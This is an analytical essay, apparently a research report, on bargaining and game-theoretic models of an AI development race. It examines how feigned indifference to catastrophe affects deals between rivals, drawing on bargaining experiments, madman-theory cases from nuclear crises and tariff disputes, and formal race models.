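Selection of this kind needs many bargainers and many rounds, and there are only two leading AI powers. It is more plausible among companies, which compete continually for capital, customers and staff. It is also more dangerous there than the evolutionary models suggest, because a shared catastrophe destroys careful companies along with reckless ones. If nothing goes wrong, a company that skipped a costly precaution has more money than its careful rival. Among the companies that survive, the ones that skipped precautions are therefore always ahead, however bad the gamble was.

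### The precautions a party stops taking

Suppose a party in a race can spend 0.06 of the prize on a precaution, such as longer testing, that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent. The party expects 0.4 of the prize if the race ends well. The precaution removes a 5 percent chance of losing that 0.4 and suffering k as well, so it is worth 0.05 × (0.4 + k) to the party. The table compares this value with the share the party would get in a deal with a rival whose k is 1, where the deal removes the 10 percent danger.

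| Party's catastrophe cost (k) | Value of the precaution | Does the party pay 0.06 for it? | Party's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | Yes | 40% |
| 1 | 0.07 | Yes | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | Indifferent | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | No | 52.5% |
| 0 | 0.02 | No | 55% |

If the party's cost falls from 1 to 0.5, it gets 0.025 more of the prize in a deal. But if the talks fail, it no longer takes the precaution, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 5 to 10 percent.

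By its original standards, the party loses 0.01, because it saves 0.06 by skipping the precaution. The rival, whose cost is still 1, loses 0.07. Their combined loss of 0.08 is more than three times what the party stood to gain from bargaining, and even that gain would have come out of the rival's share. The party may well still gain overall if the talks don't usually fail, so it has an incentive to care less even though doing so makes the pair worse off.

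A party that starts out more frightened has more to lose by making itself care less. If its cost falls from 3 to 0.5, it gains 0.125 when the talks succeed and loses 0.11, by its original standards, when they fail. It therefore comes out ahead only if they succeed at least about half the time. This calculation also counts only one precaution. A party bargains only occasionally, but its attitude to catastrophe affects every decision it makes about testing, security and when to stop.

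These shares apply if the rival expects a race without the precaution. If the rival knows that a party with a cost of 1 would take the precaution, that party gets only 47 percent of the prize, because if the talks failed, it would bear the burden of making the rival safer. Reducing its cost to 0.5 would then raise its share by 5.5 percentage points. Three of those points come from abandoning the precaution, which is the same threat that Segendorff's agents make. A party could gain those 3 points without becoming less afraid if it could commit to racing without the precaution.

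### When the pretence becomes real

A party that only meant to feign indifference can become unable to concede. Schelling describes union officials who want $2 an hour but expect management to offer $1.60. They tell their members that the company can afford $2, and even that negotiators who settle for much less are incompetent. If the members believe them, the officials can no longer accept less, even if they want to. Governments do something similar when they make public statements before a negotiation to arouse "a public opinion that permits no concessions to be made".

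Schelling notes that this tactic may not be equally available to a democracy and a dictatorship. He also warns that a party can commit itself to more than the other side can concede, and that both sides may do so at once. If American and Chinese leaders each persuaded their public that the danger from AI was exaggerated, both might find it hard to justify the sacrifices a slowdown would require, whatever they privately believed.

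The same thing could happen inside an organisation without its leader changing their mind. Suppose a chief executive has a catastrophe cost of 1 but talks in public as though it were 0.5. The managers who set budgets treat this public position as their instructions, so they value the precaution at 0.045 and refuse to pay 0.06 for it. People who share the public view are also more likely to join the organisation and less likely to leave. By the end of the negotiation, the chief executive may be the only person there willing to pay for the precaution.

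Bargaining theory can't establish how often this happens, and it would be hard to find out from outside. Schelling thought an observer could seldom tell whether a negotiator's use of such a tactic was calculated, intuitive or accidental. A company that cuts its safety budget after playing down the danger may be bluffing, may have come to believe its own statements, or may never have been very worried.

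## Do bold or reckless bargainers do better in experiments and international crises?

In laboratory bargaining, people who dislike risk tend to get slightly worse terms, as the 1981 theorem predicts, but other features of a negotiation often matter more. The evidence that boldness helps is weaker for international crises. Leaders who seem reckless or mad sometimes frighten opponents into concessions, but they also give opponents reasons to stand firm.

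### Measuring the disadvantage

To test the theorem, an experimenter has to know how risk-averse each bargainer is. The three experiments in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985) began by measuring this, asking participants to choose between gambles and sure amounts. A typical choice was between $5 for certain and a lottery that paid $16 or $4 (Roth, 1986, *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*).

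The experimenters then matched people who had tended to avoid the gambles with people who had tended to take them. Each player could win a large prize or a small one, and the two bargained over how to divide the lottery tickets. A player with 70 percent of the tickets had a 70 percent chance of the large prize and otherwise got the small one. If time ran out before they agreed, each received a third amount, the no-deal prize.

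In one game, the no-deal prize was lower than the small prize. Even a player who lost the lottery did better than with no deal, so the cautious player should have been at the usual disadvantage. In the other game, the no-deal prize was higher than the small prize, so agreeing could leave a player worse off than refusing. Here the cautious player should have got better terms, which is the exception Roth and Rothblum identified.

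The results went in the predicted direction, but Murnighan and colleagues call the support modest. With amounts like these, the theory predicts only a small effect. Suppose a bargainer with square-root utility faces a risk-neutral one, and winning the lottery pays $16, losing it pays $4, and having no deal pays $5. Nash's solution gives the square-root bargainer 51.7 percent of the lottery tickets. If losing pays $5 and having no deal pays $4, their share falls to 47.9 percent. A gap of about 4 percentage points is hard to detect among people who also differ in patience, skill and stubbornness.

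### Agreements that stand out

Roth concluded that risk aversion affected these bargains less than focal points had affected earlier ones. A focal point is an agreement that stands out to both sides as natural or fair, such as an even split. The earlier experiments had removed risk aversion as a factor by making the no-deal prize equal to the small prize. With only two possible amounts to win, Nash's solution gave each player half the tickets.

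In an experiment that Roth and Murnighan published in 1982, two players bargained over lottery tickets that set each player's chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one and $5 for the other. When the $5 player didn't know about the larger prize, agreements clustered around an equal split of the tickets. When the $5 player did know, a second cluster appeared around 80 percent of the tickets for that player, which gave both players expected winnings of $4. Knowing the other player's prize has no role in Nash's theory.

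In a related experiment, the players knew each other's prizes in tokens, an artificial commodity, instead of money, and this knowledge didn't affect the agreements in the same way. Roth thinks bargainers rely on a shared sense of which demands are credible. The argument "My prize is smaller, so I should get more tickets" is credible when the prizes are stated in dollars, but less so when they are stated in tokens.

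Rivals in an AI race also have several standards to appeal to, the most obvious being an equal waiting period. A country that is behind might ask for terms that leave the two sides equally capable, while the leader might want to preserve its lead. The choice of standard could easily matter more than which side is more afraid. A focal point such as equal waiting can also protect a frightened side, because a rival that wants better than equal terms has to justify a less obvious standard.

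What the players knew also affected how often talks failed. The failure rate was highest, at 33 percent, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player knew only their own, and the $5 player didn't know that the $20 player lacked this information. The $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was only $5, but the $5 player couldn't tell honest doubt from a bargaining ploy. Similarly, if a government sincerely sees little danger in AI, a rival that expects it to pretend could suspect that it is doing so.

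### When one side carries the risk

*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* reports experiments on deals in which only one player bears the risk of an uncertain prize. In the first, 48 students at Maastricht University bargained in pairs for up to four minutes over a prize worth €20 on average. Each pair had to agree on a fixed payment to one player. The other player, the residual claimant, took whatever was left once the size of the prize was known. If they didn't agree, both got nothing.

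In the table, every possible size of the prize is equally likely. The last column combines the experiment's payments and failure rates, assuming the prize averaged €20 when talks succeeded.

| Possible sizes of the prize | Average agreed payment to the fixed-payment player | Talks that failed | Residual claimant's average income, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €10.16 | 4.2% | €9.4 |
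| €16, €20 or €24 | €9.68 | 6.2% | €9.7 |
| €16 or €24 | €9.61 | 14.6% | €8.9 |
| €12, €20 or €28 | €9.09 | 10.4% | €9.8 |
| €12 or €28 | €8.80 | 18.8% | €9.1 |

Residual claimants got more of the prize when they carried more risk, much as the more fearful party does in a dangerous joint project. But talks failed more often, partly because the players disagreed about what was fair. With the riskiest prize, fixed-payment players thought a fair payment to them was about €9.60, while residual claimants thought it was about €8.10.

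Other participants later chose which of two prizes to bargain over as residual claimants, and they took the safer one about two thirds of the time. The riskier prize was popular only when the choice was between a sure €20 and a prize with three possible sizes. This may be because, as the table shows, these are the cases where the extra share more than made up for the extra failures.

Risk aversion lowered a player's share in either role. Other things equal, a fixed-payment player with square-root utility agreed to about €1 less than a risk-neutral one. Nash's solution predicts a difference of more than €3 when the players are dividing a sure €20 and the opponent is risk-neutral. But almost everyone who bargained over a sure €20 split it evenly, whatever their attitude to risk.

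Players could communicate only through offers, and nobody knew how risk-averse their opponent was, so the disadvantage must have come largely from the cautious players' own behaviour. When the prize was risky, the more risk-averse fixed-payment players in particular demanded less, made larger concessions and accepted more readily. This is some evidence that feigning indifference is worth less than being indifferent or using a calmer negotiator, since hiding fear does little for a negotiator who still makes timid offers.

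One finding contradicted the theory, which predicted that more risk-averse residual claimants would benefit most from an uncertain prize. Instead, the less risk-averse ones benefited most. The paper's explanation is that fixed-payment players offered enough to compensate an average person for the risk, so residual claimants who hardly minded the risk got the same compensation. A bold partner in a dangerous AI project could profit in the same way if its rival assumed it was afraid.

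### Boldness or optimism?

People may also hold out because they expect to do well if the talks fail. Suppose failure leads to a coin toss between 100 and 200 units. A risk-neutral bargainer would settle for 150, and a cautious one with square-root utility would settle for 146. But if the cautious bargainer thinks the chance of winning 200 is 54 percent, that bargainer also holds out for 150. An observer who saw only the demands couldn't tell the two bargainers apart.

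In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, Dickinson measured participants' attitudes to risk and their expectations. Participants made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $4.00 or $3.20, and a riskier one, which paid $7.70 or 20 cents. The odds of the higher payment rose with each choice. Participants then bargained with the same anonymous partner for 15 rounds. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the consequences of failing to agree were uncertain.

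The average participant was risk-averse but too optimistic about what would happen without a deal, and optimism mattered more overall than risk aversion. Optimists took more aggressive final positions and were significantly more likely to fail to reach an agreement. Risk aversion did not significantly affect how often talks failed, though there was some evidence that it made people less aggressive and reduced their earnings.

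Dickinson recommends making the consequences of failed bargaining less uncertain, whereas some earlier writers on dispute resolution had recommended keeping them uncertain so that risk-averse bargainers would be keener to settle. Dickinson's reason is that uncertainty leaves room for optimism. In an AI race, a rival that refuses to slow down may simply expect to win. If so, trying to make it more afraid of catastrophe would be less useful than giving both sides a shared estimate of who is ahead and by how much.

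### The uses of seeming mad

Students in bargaining experiments lose a few dollars when talks fail. Nuclear strategists worried that failure would be so terrible that nobody would believe a threat to cause it. A leader who would lose millions of citizens in a war has little reason to start one over a modest demand, and the other side knows it.

One proposed way to make a threat credible is for the leader making it to seem insane. The political scientist Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, traces this idea to Schelling and to Daniel Ellsberg, who lectured on the political uses of madness in 1959. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant it mostly as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

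Ellsberg described two ways to seem mad. A leader can appear unpredictable, so that an opponent sees at least a 1 percent chance of any action, including war. If war would be more than 100 times as bad for the opponent as conceding, the opponent does better to concede than to accept that risk. Alternatively, a leader can be perfectly predictable but have unusual preferences, such as not minding the losses from war or refusing to accept anything short of complete victory.

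Seeming indifferent to disaster is usually more useful than seeming irrational. Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in and 50 in a war, so it will resist if the chance of war is below 20 percent. It will give in to a leader who doesn't mind war and is therefore almost certain to carry out the threat, but it will defy one who has perhaps a 15 percent chance of attacking in a rage. McManus argues that some opponents who would yield if defiance meant certain war will defy a leader whose reaction depends on mood.

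A few studies support the idea that seeming reckless can help a bargainer. Psychologists have found that anger and volatile emotions can win concessions in negotiations. In a formal model by Acharya and Grillo, a sane leader can sometimes do better by imitating a crazy type, who makes unreasonable offers and always chooses the most aggressive option. But Sechser and Fuhrmann, in a book on nuclear coercion, found that Richard Nixon, Nikita Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats.

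### Nixon's alert

Nixon named the strategy the Madman Theory when he told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". He expected North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be begging for peace within two days.

In 1969 Nixon secretly put some American nuclear forces on a higher level of alert, hoping to scare the Soviet Union into pressing its North Vietnamese allies to negotiate. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, report that Soviet officials eventually noticed the alert but couldn't work out what it was for. There is some evidence that they connected it with their border conflict with China and thought the United States wanted them to back off. The alert did not end the war in Vietnam on American terms.

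The alert didn't get its message across, so it is a poor test of whether real fear of a mad president would have changed Soviet behavior. It does show that a rival may not understand what a reckless act is meant to signal. If a government dropped a safety test to seem unafraid of AI, its rival could think it was trying to win the race outright.

### Four kinds of madness

McManus argues that whether madness works is too broad a question. She separates leaders with extreme preferences, who still weigh consequences, from leaders who sometimes act without weighing them. She also separates madness about a particular issue, or in response to a provocation, from madness about everything. The table gives her prediction and example for each combination.

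| | Extreme preferences | Acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Only on some issues or when provoked | Helpful: Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Potentially helpful: Nikita Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis |
| On everything | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration | Harmful: Muammar al-Qaddafi against the Reagan administration |

These predictions follow from the promise that a threat contains. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the person expects not to be shot after stopping. If a leader seems eager to fight about everything, opponents expect new demands after every concession and may prefer to fight before the leader gets stronger. McManus calls this a commitment problem, because the leader can't credibly promise to leave them alone.

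This can reverse a target's decision. As before, suppose the target would lose 50 in a war and 10 by giving in. The leader has a 30 percent chance of attacking if the target resists and a 5 percent chance if it complies. The target's expected loss is then 15 if it resists and 12.5 if it complies, so it complies. But if a volatile leader has a 25 percent chance of attacking even a compliant target, the expected loss from complying rises to 22.5, and the target resists.

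Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived, fits the helpful type. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called Hitler "half mad", but after meeting him told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. According to McManus, key British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences, and they gave in partly because they hoped he only wanted to unite Germans. The German occupation of Prague in March 1939 went beyond that aim, and by the end of the month Britain had promised to defend Poland.

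McManus chose well-documented crises from a small number of candidates, and she acknowledges that other factors also affected the results. The cases make her argument plausible but don't prove it.

Indifference to an AI catastrophe is closest to extreme preferences, since one of McManus's examples is a leader who minds disaster unusually little. If a leader was careful about war and finance but thought the danger from AI was exaggerated, the indifference would count as limited to one issue, and McManus's theory would predict an advantage. A leader who enjoyed enormous gambles of every kind would look more like Saddam Hussein did to the Bush administration, and a rival might decide that no agreement with them was safe.

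### Reputations and public opinion

McManus's *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) is the first test of the madman theory on a large number of cases. She used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness, then examined how those reputations were related to general deterrence (whether a state discourages others from challenging it) and to how well leaders did once a crisis had begun.

McManus found that a reputation for madness harmed general deterrence. In crises it was sometimes harmful too, though it may have helped under certain conditions. The analysis suggests the harm comes from a commitment problem, since opponents have little reason to appease someone they expect to attack later anyway.

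News reports are a reasonable guide to what foreign governments believed, but leaders don't get reputations for madness at random. Journalists may be more likely to call a leader mad if that leader already has many enemies, who would start disputes anyway. McManus also says in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* that previous tests, including her own, had defined madness narrowly or not at all. If the most useful type of madness is rare, averaging it with the harmful types could hide its benefits.

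Experiments can assign leaders' reputations at random. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) reports five survey experiments and finds clearer support for madman theory than most earlier research had. Leaders seen as mad gained limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but the perception also hurt them significantly at home, which could cancel some of those advantages. Answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to risk a war, so the results are better evidence about first reactions than about what governments would do.

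If the public dislikes leaders who seem reckless, voters have less incentive to elect an unconcerned leader than they do in the models of strategic voting. But a politician can seem relaxed about AI without seeming mad, and may not provoke the same dislike.

### Tariffs and the madman strategy

President Donald Trump's foreign policy has revived the argument. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in April 2025 that the administration was using "strategic uncertainty" in its trade negotiations, leaving other countries unsure where it would end up. Seitz and Talmadge think this was the madman theory under another name, with three of its usual weaknesses.

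Trump didn't seem indifferent to costs. He retreated from his most extreme tariffs after markets fell that April, and later said that the trade war with China was unsustainable at its current level. Some people on Wall Street reportedly began using the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

It was also unclear what Trump wanted. At different times he justified measures against Canada by complaining about its low defence spending, its efforts against fentanyl smuggling and its trade practices. And Canada couldn't be confident that concessions would end the dispute. In Trump's first term it had agreed to replace the North American trade agreement, NAFTA, with the USMCA, which Trump then reopened.

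James D. Boys, a research fellow at University College London who has written a book on the subject, is more sympathetic. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), Boys credits the strategy with the USMCA, new trade terms with Japan and South Korea, and higher defence spending by NATO allies. He argues that people have repeatedly been wrong to assume Trump was bluffing, for example about bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and imposing tariffs on allies, so nobody can be sure that he won't carry out even an outlandish threat.

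Boys is right that Canada made concessions to get the USMCA, and his opponents are right that reopening it made later promises less valuable. The evidence can't show how much of the original gain came from seeming mad. Seitz and Talmadge attribute such successes, including some concessions by Britain, to the size of the American economy, and a calm president with the same economy might have got similar terms.

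Boys also concedes that the strategy may fail in ways that matter more for weapons than for tariffs. An opponent may call the bluff, leaving the leader to choose between backing down and carrying out the threat, or it may believe the threat and strike first. It may also doubt that a madman would keep a deal.

### A threat to race

AI rivals mostly don't have the credibility problem that the madman theory tries to solve. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because a sane leader would rather not carry it out. A threat to race if talks fail is much easier to believe, because racing is often the better choice by then.

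The catastrophe model shows how afraid a party must be before this changes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both sides race and 5 percent if only one does. Each side expects 0.4 of the prize from a race without a catastrophe, and a side that stops alone gets none of it. For a party with a catastrophe cost of 3, racing is worth 0.06 and stopping alone is worth −0.15, so its threat to race is believable despite its fear. Stopping alone is better only if its catastrophe cost is above 7.2.

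A party this frightened has the most to gain from seeming reckless, because a rival that knew the truth could refuse to make any concessions and wait for it to stop. Seeming indifferent doesn't make a less frightened party's threat to race much more credible, so any gain is the ordinary bargaining advantage of feigned indifference.

The threat comes with a promise that the danger will end if the other side concedes, and that promise is harder to make believable for AI than for missiles. A leader can end the danger from a missile by deciding not to launch it. An AI catastrophe would be an accident of development, and it could happen months after an agreement if one side tested its systems carelessly. A party indifferent to that risk will test carefully only if inspectors are watching or someone is paying it to.

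A rival should therefore offer less for a deal with a party that seems indifferent to the danger. If the rival's cost is 1, the indifferent party's cost is zero, and the rival expects a deal to remove the whole 10 percent danger, the indifferent party gets 55 percent of the prize. If the rival expects enough cheating to leave a 5 percent danger, that share falls to about 52.6 percent, and the two sides also have less joint gain to divide.

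The laboratory evidence applies best to the parts of an AI negotiation that resemble dividing money, such as how many chips one side may buy. The stakes in these games were small, and the players could harm each other only by refusing to agree. We can learn from the games how being cautious about one's share affects bargaining, but not how people behave when failure might kill everyone, including the person making the threat.

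The historical evidence involves threats of that size, but every nuclear crisis that scholars can study ended without a nuclear war. If a reckless tactic carried a small chance of causing one, the record includes only the concessions it won, so the tactic will look safer than it was.

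## What happens to an AI race when each side looks indifferent to a shared catastrophe?

Racing is what happens if talks fail, but it is also a choice each side makes for itself, based partly on what it expects the other side to do. A side that plays down its fear of catastrophe to get a larger share of a deal may also convince its rival that there is no point in holding back.

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, the team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Any team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Later models give different results on whether fear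 of a disaster can stop teams from doing this.

### Deploying first or second

The most pessimistic answer comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two risk-neutral countries are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human intellectual tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gets a system worth V if it turns out to be safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss D. In the winner-takes-all version, the second country gets nothing from a safe system, but it suffers the same loss from an unsafe one. The payoffs are therefore:

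Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose the system is worth 40, deploying it costs 9, and it has a 90 percent chance of being safe.

| Loss from a catastrophe (D) | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Advantage of going first |
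|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 9 | −18 | 27 |
| 360 | −9 | −36 | 27 |
| 720 | −45 | −72 | 27 |

In the last two rows, a country expects to lose by deploying, but to lose even more if its rival deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. It starts at I/π, which is 10 in this example regardless of D, and ends at the prize where deploying first breaks even. That upper limit rises from 50 when D is 360 to 90 when D is 720, so the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

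Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to be safe, so the danger counts only against attacking. With the same numbers and a D of 360, a country would attack only for a prize above 50, instead of 10. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster wouldn't slow the race by itself. Both countries might conclude that D is larger than they had thought, but the advantage of going first would still be 27.

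Fear of catastrophe can even make a country move faster if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and the rival's has an 89 percent chance. Going first then also lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 3.6 when D is 360. The smallest prize for which the country would go first falls from 10 to 6, or to 2 if D is 720. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium and points out that the leaders of several AI companies have justified racing with similar reasoning.

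### If the rival might wait

If Tan is right, fear doesn't hold back a side that is racing. Pretending to be indifferent to a catastrophe could then do little harm to the chances of a slowdown, because the rival would be racing anyway.

But the calculation compares only going first with going second. When D is 360, both countries would do better if neither deployed, since each would get zero instead of −9 or −36. Tan deliberately leaves out this possibility because the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation modeled the earlier decision about whether to race and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage.

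D matters again if the rival might wait. Suppose a country can deploy now or wait. If it waits, either the rival deploys first or neither country deploys. When D is 360, the country loses 9 by deploying now. By waiting, it loses 36 if the rival deploys and nothing otherwise, so waiting is better if the rival is less than 25 percent likely to deploy. When D is 720, waiting is better if that chance is below 62.5 percent. When D is 180, deploying is always better because the prize outweighs the danger.

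So fear does restrain a country that thinks its rival might hold back, and the more frightened the country is, the more strongly it can suspect its rival of deploying and still wait. Tan's suicide region is also the region where mutual restraint is possible, because each country there wants to do whatever it is sure the other will do, whether that is deploying or waiting.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

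*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, up to a maximum speed, and can slow down, stop or restart at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a steady speed below that maximum. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only when at least one firm's AI is past the threshold. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, can grow as the leading firm gets further past it.

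The paper focuses on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance as fast as safety does. If they are level with each other but slightly past the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it.

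Which pattern is stable depends on the effective hazard, a single number summarising how dangerous a race from the threshold would be. Let g be the speed of safety as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own AI improves at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's AI does.

| Effective hazard | Stable patterns |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
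| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up some growth but avoids some of the damage from its rival's progress, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing gives up the growth without avoiding the damage, so it loses (1 − g)α. In the middle range, the danger justifies slowing down together but not alone.

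In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. For firms that are level at the threshold, pacing permanently is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing is worth 0.345. If one firm is slightly ahead, its decision depends on how it expects its rival to respond. If the leader slows down and the rival responds by pacing, both stay safe permanently. But if the rival will race regardless, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than racing at once.

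A disaster costs these firms only their future profits. Their catastrophe cost in the catastrophe model is therefore zero, but they still pace if the hazard is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. A rival may therefore be willing to pace even if it seems not to care about humanity. A rival that seems to think disaster is unlikely is more worrying, because it may believe the hazard is below the lower cutoff, where only racing makes sense.

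Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company's internal AI may be well ahead of anything it has released. If new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival can react. In the middle range of hazard, pacing then survives only if this delay is short enough. With a constant hazard and the example's growth and discount rates, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is above 1.

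Pacing can also become impossible if the firms start too late. AI already beyond the threshold remains dangerous during a pause, so if safety is far behind, the firms would face a long wait at high risk and would prefer to keep racing. A government that holds out for better terms while development continues could therefore lose the chance of a slowdown.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

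Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, frame the question around how much two states fear losing control of superintelligent AI. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. If the winner raced, both states face a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, there is no danger. A state that pauses slows down but can still win, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a permanent halt.

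The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the value of a safe win. Depending on C, the gap in capability and how much better it is to win than to lose, the states find themselves in one of four strategic worlds:

- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the other races to overtake it.
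- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

The paper's formulas give the following limits for two equally capable states.

| Conditions | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and capability largely decides who wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but the loser still gets 30 percent of the value of a safe win | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but who wins is more uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

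Between the two limits, the states are in the world of Trust. Suppose C is 5 under the conditions in the first row. A mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each state, and a mutual race is worth −0.33. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state gets 0.08 and the pausing state gets −0.43. Each state therefore does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

When the winner takes everything, C is on the same scale as the catastrophe cost k. Jones's assumptions about growth and the value of life implied costs from 1.5 to 16. In the first row, this range runs from just inside Preemption, through Trust, to well inside Safe Harmony. Reasonable people could therefore accept the model and the 15 percent risk and still disagree about which of these worlds they are in.

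A large lead can produce Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides paused, and the other conditions match the first row. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader's chance of winning is high enough that it pauses even though its rival is racing. The follower races because cutting corners roughly triples its chance of winning, from 12 to 38 percent.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments set up. This evidence suggests that more people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show whether any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, let alone 8.9 times.

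### Why the models disagree

Tan assumes that someone is about to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can pause, watch each other and resume. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states can choose the careful course. They therefore disagree largely about whether a country should treat its rival's deployment as certain.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country shouldn't race. It says that no country is bound to race, and that one that starts may convince its opponents that they must race too, or lead them to conclude wrongly that mutual restraint isn't feasible. The belief that there is a race can therefore be self-fulfilling. But the paper takes no position on whether a country should race if its opponent is certain to, which is the case Tan analyses.

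They also start from a payoff table in which racing is better whatever the opponent does. To account for catastrophic risks and doubts that the winner could dominate everyone else, they lower the payoff from racing alone to match the payoff from mutual restraint. With those numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the opponent races. Their case for restraint therefore relies heavily on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim about influencing the opponent.

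The models also differ on how bad it is to lose. Tan's formulas give the second country a payoff of zero if the first country's AI is safe, the same as if nobody had deployed. But Tan's text describes losing as the end of the country's sovereignty. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe with a D of 360, a country that waited while its rival deployed would have an expected loss of 360 instead of 36. Waiting would then be better only if the rival's chance of deploying were below 2.5 percent, instead of 25 percent. Two states that saw losing this way might behave as Tan predicts, even if each would rather that nobody deployed.

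A pause is possible in Roussel and colleagues' model because they assume a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. If the two were equally bad, C would be zero when the winner takes everything, and equal rivals would race under all the conditions in the table.

The effect of greater danger on a race also depends on whether stopping removes the danger. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), considers what happens if AI that already exists stays dangerous for good. Greater danger then prolongs the race, because firms that may soon be destroyed anyway have less of a future to protect. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, raising the background risk from 10 to 40 percent a year makes any further increase in risk matter only 40 percent as much. In their September model, by contrast, safety eventually catches up if a firm waits, so greater danger favours pacing.

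Tan's assumption looks too strong for companies in 2026. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so". Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh report. These preferences match the Trust world, as do the calls later that year to pace the frontier. Such remarks are easy to make, but they at least make it unreasonable to treat every rival's deployment as certain. Tan's assumption is more plausible in the last weeks of a race, when one side believes the other is about to deploy.

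### What apparent indifference does to the rival's choice

None of these models includes a party that hides its fear, and Roussel and colleagues leave beliefs about the other side's C to future work. The effects of feigned indifference are therefore inferences from the models, not proven results.

A version of the catastrophe model shows why pretending to be indifferent to catastrophe can ruin one deal and win another. Suppose each side would lose 3 in a catastrophe and gets half the prize if both pace. If both race, there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise each gets 0.4 of the prize. If only one side races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. The table shows one side's payoffs for different levels of danger from a lone racer.

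| Danger from a lone racer | This side's choice | Payoff if the rival paces | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pace | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| 10% | Race | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 1% | Pace | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1% | Race | 0.76 | 0.06 |

When a lone racer is as dangerous as two, it is stable for both sides to pace or for both to race. If one side convinces its rival that a catastrophe would do it no harm, the rival expects it to race, because such a side would get 0.72 from racing alone and only 0.50 if both paced. The rival then races too, since pacing alone would give it −0.12 instead of 0.06. The side that pretended also gets 0.06, but it could have got 0.50 by being honest.

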